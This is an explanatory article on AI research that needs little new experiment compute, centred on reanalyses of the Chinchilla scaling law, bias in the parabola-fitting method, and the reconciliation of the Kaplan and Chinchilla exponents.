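# AI research that needs little new compute: reanalysis, shared runs and debugging

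## Which research tasks need little new compute

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly experimental. Researchers form an idea about how to build or train a model, run the training on specialised chips, and compare the results with earlier ones. The chips are expensive and every laboratory has a limited number of them, so computing power ("compute") limits how many experiments it can run. Some research, though, needs few or no new experiments. Researchers fit new formulas to published results, study saved copies of models that someone else trained, read the records of old experiments, and look for mistakes in code. How much this work can achieve affects how fast AI could advance if laboratories gained many more researchers, human or artificial, without gaining more chips.

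### A training experiment from idea to result

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a word. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. Small research models have millions of them, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training passes text through the model and slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

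The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so a lower loss is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.5 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 3%. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token.

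Suppose a researcher suspects that duplicate documents in the training text do harm. She writes a script to remove them and trains a model of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of the cleaned text. By the rule of thumb, that takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI training, would need three hours and twenty minutes at a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Training one model once with one group of settings is called a run.

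She can't interpret the run without a baseline, an unchanged run for comparison, which here means training the same model on the uncleaned text. Suppose the baseline ends at a loss of 3.50 and the run on cleaned text ends at 3.46, both measured on text that neither model saw in training. The gap might be luck, because training starts from random parameters, or the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, might have suited the cleaned text better. So she plans a sweep, a set of runs that varies the settings systematically. Training on both texts with three learning rates and two random starts takes twelve runs and forty GPU-hours. If the cleaned text gives a lower loss at every learning rate, and by more than the two random starts differ from each other, she has evidence that cleaning helped.

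The sweep also leaves behind checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training, and logs. A log contains a run's losses, settings and errors or, where an AI agent did the work, the full transcript of its actions. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), one AI agent submitted roughly 150 jobs over about ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. A tracking service recorded measurements throughout every run, and when a change failed, the agent removed it from the code but kept it in the log. Anyone with those records could use them to study questions the agent never raised, without any more training. Drawing new conclusions from existing data in this way is called reanalysis. It often produces a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or compute.

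Arguments about AI research often confuse two uses of compute. Experiment compute is what a laboratory uses to train and test models in order to learn something, rather than to serve users. Inference compute is what it uses to run trained models, including AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate inputs to progress. It cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest was experimental. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of this process, uses "compute" to mean the inference compute that runs automated researchers. A claim that "compute is the bottleneck" can therefore mean different things in the two papers.

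### The steps of AI research

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. He sorted their work into a cycle of tasks. He did not measure how much compute each task uses, so the last column below is based on what each task involves.

| Step | What it consists of | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
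| Planning | Choosing a direction; working out which experiment would tell two hypotheses apart | None |
| Writing code | Building a first version of a new model design or dataset; making working code faster | A little, for short tests and timing |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, changing the code | Small trial runs, sometimes many |
| Launching runs | Allocating chips, scheduling jobs, dealing with network and hardware faults | Little for the work itself; the runs it starts take most of the total |
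| Monitoring runs | Checking logs for faults and getting a broken run going again | None beyond the runs under watch |
| Analysing results | Judging whether the results bear out the hypothesis; reading individual examples | None, if the outputs already exist |

The interviewees also spent time on communication and on studying other people's work, neither of which needs experiment compute.

Debugging is hard to place among these steps because a bug in a first version starts its own small cycle of guesses and trial runs within the larger one. When a checkpoint from an outside library does not load properly, one interviewee tries it on a single machine, checks whether the model trains as expected, and then adds the complications back one at a time. Each check is a run, though a tiny one. Another interviewee estimated that a fairly complex training method takes about five rounds of debugging.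 Debugging mostly takes up the researcher's time, and all eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming.

The work of launching and monitoring experiments depends heavily on their scale. Only two of the eight described running experiments as substantial work in itself, and one of them kept a large spreadsheet of planned jobs and their start times. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them.

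Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a newer and finer list, modelled on the US government's database of occupations. It breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). OpenAI then used those headings to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code to carry out tasks over many steps. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Much of the new AI labour has therefore gone into the steps closest to a run.

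### Standalone and run-supporting work

Research is compute-light if giving it more compute for new experiments does not make it more valuable. Much of the work in the table fits this definition, but it falls into two kinds, which a chip shortage affects very differently.

Standalone work yields a result by itself. One of Owen's interviewees proposed working out scaling laws for a particular application as a test for AI systems. In Owen's summary, the system starts from existing experimental data. This produces a new formula without training a model. Another interviewee described going through an existing model's recorded test performance to find its weak spots, such as a subtask where the model gets half the items right and most of its errors come from one behaviour.

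Run-supporting work has value only through runs that the laboratory makes anyway. For example, when someone fixes code that fails to load a checkpoint, researchers learn nothing until they train a model with the fixed code. Watching a large run for hardware faults is another example.

One way to tell these two kinds of work apart is to ask whether the work would still be useful if the laboratory lost its chips for experiments. The scaling law and the diagnosis of the weak model would be, but the repaired script and the engineer's monitoring would have no use until experiments could run again.

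The same activity can be run-supporting or standalone. Reading code is run-supporting when the code is one's own training script, and standalone when it turns up a mistake that overturns a published result. A project can also begin as standalone work and later need runs, as when researchers trace a model's errors to one behaviour and then train that behaviour away.

Standalone work is limited by what the people who produced its data chose to vary. A later reader could use the twelve-run sweep above to check whether the learning rate matters more on uncleaned text, but not whether the benefit of cleaning shrinks in larger models, because all twelve models were the same size. Someone would have to train models of other sizes to find that out.

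### What extra labour can do with fixed compute

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, asked five researchers at leading AI companies to consider an extreme case for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In it, 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast replace each employee, giving the company 900 times the research labour. The researchers thought that compute for experiments would probably still hold back progress, but that the extra labour could probably get significantly more insight out of the limited compute. It might do so in three ways.

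It can answer questions from existing data, which is the standalone work just described and leaves the chips free for something else.

Researchers can do more with the same compute by wasting less of it. A run is wasted if a bug spoils it or if its result would not have changed anyone's mind, and chips also sit idle while someone decides what to do next. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured this waste for AI research agents, using nine tasks on a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. Over 148 runs by agents, 52% of the GPU time went to work the task needed, 22% went to work it did not need, and 26% was idle. Without that waste, the agents could have done a little under twice as much needed work in the same GPU time. This is a high estimate of the possible savings in general, because the developers kept only tasks on which waste persisted.

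GPU time saved in this way will probably be used for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI put security restrictions on its Astra models, and their share of the GPUs it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Extra labour can also reduce the compute each run needs or make the run more informative. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists methods such as running experiments at smaller scale, designing them better, stopping them early where possible, and optimising the code. The researcher with the duplicate documents could use a model of 25 million parameters and cut her forty GPU-hours to ten. She could also stop testing a learning rate that is clearly doing worse than the others after the first hour.

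Small runs save compute only if their results predict those of large runs, and the evidence on this is thin. One of Owen's interviewees pointed to training methods that never worked on small models but now work at very large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed, and says that much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the laboratories seems to know whether they do.

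Only work on existing data needs no new runs. Avoiding waste and improving runs get more from a fixed compute budget, but once no run is wasted and every run uses as little compute as it usefully can, additional researchers have nothing left to improve. Useful parallel labour (the number of researchers, human or AI, who can work at once and still add to the result) depends on how much work of each kind there is.

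### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Until recently, this was mostly a matter of how to organise a research team, but AI agents have increased the working time available for research. According to OpenAI, before June 2026 the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By the middle of August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Chip capacity is also growing fast, but less so. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months.

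An agent-workday isn't equivalent to a human workday, since people still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company notes that its compute grew over the same period, so the increase can't all be credited to the agents. It calls compute "another gating factor for progress" and expects that it may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

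An agent that refits old data uses no experiment compute, but it still occupies chips that could be used for training. According to OpenAI's July 2026 product announcement, *GPT‑5.6*, the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents internally grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI gave no starting figure, but the share must have begun at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. The current share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any laboratory spends on inference for research. In 2024, three of Owen's interviewees suggested that if automated research needed a lot of compute, laboratories might prefer to use their spare chips for experiments and larger models.

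## Refitting the Chinchilla scaling law from published figures

Refitting a scaling law is a research project in itself, and one of the most influential of these laws came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test.

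Two years later, without training any models, four researchers at Epoch AI rebuilt more than half of the data from one figure in the Chinchilla paper and found that one of its three estimates of the law was badly off (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*).

### The loss formula and the best split of a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the final loss of a run with a formula in two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

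L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. Fitting the law means choosing E, A, B, α and β so that the formula's losses match those of real runs. The exponents α and β determine how fast each extra loss shrinks as model size and training increase. With α at 0.35, doubling the model's size removes about a fifth of the extra loss from limited size.

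By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, the compute budget is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. At the best size, making the model slightly larger would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as it raised the training penalty, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Putting D = C/(6N) into that condition gives the best size N* and the best number of tokens D*:

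N* = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

D* = C/(6N*)

The exponent a matters most to anyone planning a larger model. If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and a laboratory with four times the compute should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. If β is larger than α, the training penalty shrinks faster, so more of any extra compute should go into size. An earlier scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put a at 0.73. By that estimate, the same laboratory should train a model almost three times as large on only about one and a half times as much text.

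### Three ways to fit the law

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. In Approach 1, they trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to about 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time. They found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, then fitted a power law relating the sizes of those models to compute. The fit gave a = 0.50.

In Approach 2, Hoffmann et al. chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving larger models less text so that every run used the same compute. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, so they fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and took its minimum as the best size for that budget. They then fitted a power law to best size as a function of compute and got an exponent of 0.49.

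Approach 3 fits the whole formula to the final losses of the runs from the other two approaches. A numerical optimizer adjusts E, A, B, α and β to reduce the misfit until it stops falling. In the resulting fit, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.46. Approach 3 is the only one of the three that predicts the loss for any combination of size and tokens. Laboratories often train a small model for longer than the optimum because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and they need the full formula to estimate how much loss they give up.

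The small differences between the exponents 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 matter because the law is extrapolated far beyond the data. Chinchilla's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in Approach 2. For Gopher's budget, Approach 1 gives a best size of 67 billion parameters, while Approach 3, whose fit turned out to be faulty, gives 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues placed the optimum between 40 and 70 billion and chose the upper end for Chinchilla, citing the dataset and computational efficiency.

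### Recovering 245 runs from one figure

DeepMind did not release the results of its runs, but the Chinchilla paper includes a scatter plot with a dot for each of many runs. A dot's horizontal position shows the run's compute, its vertical position the model's size, and its colour the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data from the plot in five steps.

1. They downloaded the paper as a PDF and saved the figure as SVG, a format that stores a drawing as a text list of shapes. This worked only because DeepMind had made the plot as vector graphics. An ordinary image file stores the colour of each pixel and no list of dots.
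2. They read the position and fill colour of every dot from the list.
3. They used the axis labels to convert positions into compute and model size. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each label sat at the value it named.
4. They converted colours into losses using the colour bar beside the plot, which runs from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale. The bar has only 256 shades, so a recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01.
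5. Dividing a run's compute by six times its model size gives its number of training tokens.

This produced 245 runs. Five had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute, and also had the fewest tokens per parameter (under 0.4). Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the high losses and used only the other 240 runs in the main fit.

One run at the largest of the nine budgets would occupy a GPU for about 8,300 hours at a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Anyone with a PDF reader can get that run's loss from the published figures to within 0.01.

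### What the refit found

Besiroglu and colleagues then repeated Approach 3 as the paper describes it, with the same loss function and the same grid of 4,500 starting points for the optimizer. The loss function, the Huber loss, grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. To estimate uncertainty they bootstrapped, refitting the formula to 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, each drawn from the original 240 with repeats allowed. The whole job runs in a browser-based Colab notebook.

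| | Published fit, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Besiroglu and colleagues list the published exponent as 0.454. Calculating it from the unrounded α and β gives 0.456, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.

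The refitted exponent agrees with the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other two approaches, while the published 0.46 agreed only loosely. The refitted E and β differ from the published values by far more than chance would explain. The refit leaves B very uncertain, and putting the five odd runs back in raises B's estimate to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. This barely changes the exponent a, which becomes 0.512, because B and β change together. The recovered data therefore constrain how to divide a compute budget much more tightly than they constrain the separate values of B and β.

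The published uncertainty was also suspiciously small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. The refit, based on 240 runs, has a standard error of 0.018, which makes its 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or fifty times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so matching the published interval would take 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, and Hoffmann and colleagues had somewhat more than 400.

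### Two causes, one of them only the original team could confirm

Rounding explains most of the visible misfit. The paper's text prints β as 0.28, but comments left in the manuscript's source files give 0.2849. These values differ by less than 2%, but the effect on the training penalty is larger because D is very large. For a run on 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 makes the penalty 13% too large (0.34 instead of 0.30).

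The unrounded values still fit worse than the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the data, where higher is better. On the 240 runs, the log-likelihood is 562 for the rounded values, 838 for the unrounded values and 880 for the refit. Correcting the rounding closes nearly nine tenths of the gap between the rounded values and the refit, but the error that matters for planning remains.

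That mistake came from the optimizer stopping too early. An optimizer usually stops when another step would improve the misfit by less than a fixed threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over their runs instead of adding them up. Averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement in the misfit 400 times smaller but leaves the threshold unchanged, so the optimizer stopped before it had reached the best values. The same thing happened in every bootstrap refit. The parameters barely moved from their starting point, so all the refits gave nearly the same answer and the interval came out far too narrow.

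Besiroglu and colleagues could show from the figure that the published fit was poor and that its interval was impossible, but they couldn't see why. They learned about the averaging after publishing their first version, when a lead author of the DeepMind paper explained it. They couldn't have found it by refitting without the original code.

### The example of Chinchilla's own budget

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute C is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, and C/6 is 9.8 × 10²².

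With the refitted parameters, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, so their ratio is 0.220. Raising this ratio to the power 1/(α+β) = 1.401 gives G = 0.120. The other factor is (9.8 × 10²²)^0.5126, or about 6.10 × 10¹¹. Multiplying the two gives a best model size of about 73 billion parameters. Dividing 9.8 × 10²² by that size gives 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 per parameter.

With the unrounded published parameters, the ratio αA/βB is 1.178 and G is 1.30. The other factor is (9.8 × 10²²)^0.4565, or about 3.13 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying the two factors gives a best size of 41 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 59 tokens per parameter. The rounded values in the paper's text give 32 billion parameters and 93 tokens per parameter.

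Besiroglu and colleagues give the best ratio as around 20 tokens per parameter for the refit and approximately 70 for the published fit. Those figures are consistent with the calculation here, because the best ratio changes slowly with the compute budget and the published formula reaches 70 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times Chinchilla's budget. Chinchilla used a ratio of 20, so the faulty fit was inconsistent with the model DeepMind had trained.

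Training with the wrong ratio of tokens to parameters raises the final loss only slightly. If the refitted formula is right, a model of 41 billion parameters trained with this compute budget would end at a loss of 1.977, compared with 1.974 for the best model. But at this scale even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute, and a laboratory that split its budget optimally could reach 1.977 with about 11% less.

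DeepMind avoided this problem because it had picked the upper end of its range, but other researchers relied on the published parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues list several such studies in a summary for Epoch AI, including one on trading training cost against the cost of running a model, one on the carbon footprint of training, and several by Epoch's own researchers. The formula also matters for forecasts of how much further loss could fall with larger models. Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 above the floor E on the published fit, but only 0.16 above it on the refit.

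### An outside check on the recovered data

Recovered data can contain mistakes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, repeated the extraction directly from the drawing commands in the PDF, without converting it to SVG. The resulting values for compute agreed with those of Besiroglu and colleagues to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The blogger attributed this difference to how they had estimated the height of the axis labels, moved three of the labels, and refitted the law.

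The blogger was probably wrong to blame the extraction. He had fixed the scale with a dashed line that he took to mark exactly 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu, who worked on the replication, replied to his query that the line was probably nearer 39.5 or 39.6 billion. The blogger then checked the companion plot, which has model size on its other axis, and found the line at 39.554 billion. He concluded that this difference was enough to produce the 10% gap. His post still opens with a claim to have found errors in the extraction, and it still prints the "corrected" label positions, which assume a line at exactly 40 billion. A line at 39.554 billion gives the label positions in the original replication code, to within a thousandth of a unit.

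The refit with the moved labels is still useful as a test of how much an extraction error would matter. Moving the labels changes the size of a model with 100 million parameters by about 8%. The fitted E goes from 1.82 to 1.80 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, while β stays at 0.37. No parameter moves by much more than one standard error. The blogger needed almost no compute for this because Besiroglu and colleagues had released their data and code with the paper.

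### Bias in the parabola method

The replication seemed to support Approach 2, since the refit agreed with it. Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used the method. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it has its own bias, even with perfect data.

The bias comes from fitting a parabola to a loss curve that isn't one. Let x be the logarithm of a model's size relative to the best size for its budget. At fixed compute, the loss is E + P·e^(−αx) + Q·e^(βx), where P and Q are the losses added by limited model size and limited training at the best size. If α equals β, the curve is symmetric and a parabola finds its lowest point exactly. Otherwise one side is steeper, and because a parabola is symmetric, the lowest point of the best-fitting one shifts towards the shallower side. The shift grows with the difference between α and β. It also grows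 with the range of model sizes in the sweep, because the true curve is less like a parabola further from its lowest point.

Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the study, fits parabolas to noiseless losses generated from the published Chinchilla formula, for models between an eighth and eight times the best size. At 10²⁴ FLOP the formula's true optimum is 4.04 trillion tokens, but the parabola method gave 3.92 trillion, 2.9% too few. When the formula's exponents differed by a factor of three, the shortfall grew to 14%. The fitted exponent a was still correct in both cases, because the error is the same percentage at every budget and so shifts the line without changing its slope.

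A worse problem in real sweeps is that researchers have to guess where the loss minimum is before they train anything. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the fitted line again shifts but keeps its slope. If the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the slope changes, and the error increases the further a laboratory extrapolates. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, although they describe the errors there only qualitatively.

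To estimate how much the bias might matter, Czech and colleagues used Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As with Chinchilla, they had to work from a published figure, so they extracted the points on Meta's fixed-budget curves with the SVG method of Besiroglu and colleagues. Fitting parabolas to these points gave an exponent for training tokens (1 − a) of 0.5368. The close match to Meta's reported 0.537 is good evidence that the extraction worked.

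They then fitted the full formula to the same points. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than the full formula, and therefore a smaller model. As in the 11% Chinchilla example, Czech and colleagues measure the waste as the share of the budget that a laboratory could have saved while reaching the same loss. The waste was 6.5%, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. They assume that a GPU costs $2 an hour and does useful work at half its peak speed. The dollar figure implies a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, twice what Nvidia's H100 chip reaches in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so the same waste could cost nearer $2.8 million.

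Cleaning the data removes most of the waste. Czech and colleagues wrote filters that remove duplicate points, points far to one side of the valley, and whole budgets where the curve is too flat to show a clear bottom. After filtering, the parabola method and the full formula gave nearly identical recommendations for Llama 3, and the waste became negligible. On the recovered Chinchilla data, the same filters cut the waste at Chinchilla's budget from 37.9% to 12.5%. The filters for off-centre points and flat curves accounted for almost all of the improvement on the Llama 3 data. This suggests that the 6.5% came from which models Meta trained at each budget and had little to do with the mathematical shift described above. α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3, and a simulation with its fitted exponents and badly placed sweeps produced only 0.2% waste.

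That finding is more useful to a laboratory than the headline number because the laboratory can act on it without new training runs. Before extrapolating a sweep, it can drop the lopsided points and check whether the two methods still disagree.

The 6.5% is an estimate of how far two fits disagree, calculated by treating the full formula as correct. Nobody has trained the larger model on less text to see whether it does better. A direct test would take another run of the same size, which would use about fifteen times the compute that the better split is supposed to save. Czech and colleagues trained no models, and their evidence is the recovered points and tens of thousands of curve fits to simulated losses.

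They also explain why the optimizer in Approach 3 can so easily stop too early. Near the best fit, changing α or β alters the fitting error sharply, while changing A or B hardly alters it. In one of their simulated examples, the steepest direction was about 350 billion times as steep as the flattest. An optimizer can settle α and β, then stop because the fit has almost ceased to improve, with A and B still far off. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so they solve for those three exactly with ordinary least squares. The optimizer then has to search only over α and β, and the ratio of steepest to flattest drops to about 11.

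### How much depends on the missing runs

While checking their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to the 217 recovered Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOP. They got α = 0.351 and β = 0.459, which gives a = 0.567. They did not offer this as a new estimate of the law. At Chinchilla's compute budget, it implies that the best model has about 126 billion parameters and 6 training tokens per parameter, compared with 73 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Both fits describe the recovered runs well. They use different measures of misfit and, probably more importantly, differ in whether they include the largest runs.

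Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this in an appendix, where they split their best runs into thirds by compute and found that the smallest models gave different projections from the largest. They left the question for later work. Besiroglu and colleagues say their fit is consistent with anything between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP and above.

The original data would narrow this down somewhat by replacing losses read from a colour bar with exact ones, adding the 150 or more runs that the figure leaves out, and perhaps explaining the five runs that went so badly. Finding out what happens at budgets that DeepMind never swept would still require training more models. DeepMind has not released the data, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) still tests its newer formula on the 245 rows that Besiroglu and colleagues read off the plot.

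## Why two scaling studies disagreed: reanalysis against 900 new runs

This refitting doesn't explain why DeepMind's law contradicted the one OpenAI had published two years earlier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50. In 2024 two groups independently looked for the cause and reached partly overlapping answers. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked almost entirely from formulas and numbers in the two papers. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained more than 900 models.

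### What the two laws recommended

The two exponents imply very different model sizes at large budgets. For Chinchilla's training budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's law gives a best size of about 820 billion parameters, nearly twelve times Chinchilla's, which leaves enough compute for only 120 billion tokens.

Nobody built a model with so few tokens per parameter, but laboratories moved in the direction Kaplan and colleagues recommended. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. If the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is right, the 820-billion-parameter model would end at a loss of about 2.04, which a model with a good balance of parameters and tokens could reach with about 15% of the compute. The larger model would probably do even worse than that, because it would have as few tokens per parameter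 as the five odd runs in the recovered data.

Kaplan's 0.73 was already corrected from a raw exponent of 0.88. For most runs, Kaplan and colleagues had used a batch (the text a model processes between two updates of its parameters) of 524,288 tokens, which is wastefully large for small models. They used a formula to estimate how much compute each run would have needed with small batches. The estimate is about a third of the actual compute for a run with a loss of 4, and about two thirds for a run with a loss of 3. Small runs have higher losses, so the correction reduced their compute by a larger factor, which widened the range of compute across runs and lowered the exponent.

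Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the disagreement. The learning rate normally climbs from zero during a warmup period and then decays, often along a cosine curve, to nearly zero at the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues planned the same decay, over about 131 billion tokens, for every model and used the losses at intermediate points as the results of shorter runs. At those points the learning rate is still high, and the loss is worse than if the schedule had ended there. This makes training on less text look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched decay raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent. They also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

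### Recounting the parameters

Pearce and Song looked at how each study counted parameters and compute. A language model begins by looking up every token in a matrix that has one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this matrix out of both the model's size and its compute because, without it, models of different depths fell on one curve of loss against size. Hoffmann and colleagues counted all the parameters.

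Leaving out the embeddings makes a large difference only in small models. The embedding matrix grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows as the number of layers times the width squared. If layers and width grow together, the rest grows as the cube of the width, so the embeddings grow as the cube root of the rest. Writing N for the parameters without embeddings and N_T for the total gives

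N_T = N + ωN^(1/3)

where ω depends on the vocabulary and on the model's proportions. Pearce and Song checked this against the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper. When they let the exponent vary, the best fit was 0.34, close to one third, with ω = 47,491. With these numbers, increasing N from 1 million to 10 million raises the total only from 5.7 million to 20 million. Increasing N from 1 billion to 10 billion raises the total almost tenfold.

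They then put N_T into the Chinchilla loss formula in place of the model's size, kept Kaplan's way of counting compute (6ND), and solved for the N with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The best N no longer follows a power law. At N = 1 million, making the counted part of the model 10% larger adds 10% to the compute on Kaplan's count but makes the whole model only about 4.5% larger. This favors a small model trained on a lot of text. As the budget grows, the embeddings become a smaller share of the model, so a 10% increase in N makes the whole model closer to 10% larger. The best N therefore grows faster than the square root of compute.

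How much faster depends on the scale. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, Pearce and Song's formula gives these local exponents:

| Parameters without embeddings | Local exponent |
|---|---|
| A few hundred or fewer | 0.76 |
| 1.9 million | 0.98 (the peak) |
| 10 million | 0.85 |
| 330 million | 0.56 |
| No upper limit | 0.51 |

Fitting one straight line across this range gives a value somewhere in between. To find that value, Pearce and Song simulated the training curves of 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, the range that Kaplan and colleagues had covered. They took the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a power law, as in Hoffmann's Approach 1. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the constants published in the Chinchilla paper.

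The value closer to Kaplan's 0.73 therefore comes from the faulty constants, which give 0.46 when the count includes all parameters. The size of the shift is better evidence than the match with Kaplan's value, because leaving out the embeddings adds a little under 0.3 to the exponent with either set of constants.

The same simulation explains most of a second disagreement, about how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as compute to the power −0.057. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor E falls as compute to the power −0.178. Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, to their simulated small models and got an exponent of −0.069.

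The simulation's precise values are doubtful for two reasons. First, DeepMind's smallest model had about 44 million parameters, and about fourteen of the twenty simulated models are smaller than that, so most of the curves extrapolate the Chinchilla formula downwards. Second, Pearce and Song took ω from DeepMind's models, which had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Kaplan's models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and also learned an embedding for each of 1,024 positions in the text. With those numbers, the same derivation gives an ω closer to 77,000, which moves the peak in the exponent to larger models.

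### Five tiny models

After the analysis, Pearce and Song trained five real models as a check. The models had between 0.8 million and 4.6 million total parameters and learned from the BookCorpus dataset, reading only 16 tokens at a time. Each trained on 262 million or 524 million tokens, at the best of four learning rates and without decay. The exponent was 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when excluding embeddings.

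By the usual rule of thumb, these runs took about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total across all four learning rates. A GPU sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would finish them in about twenty minutes.

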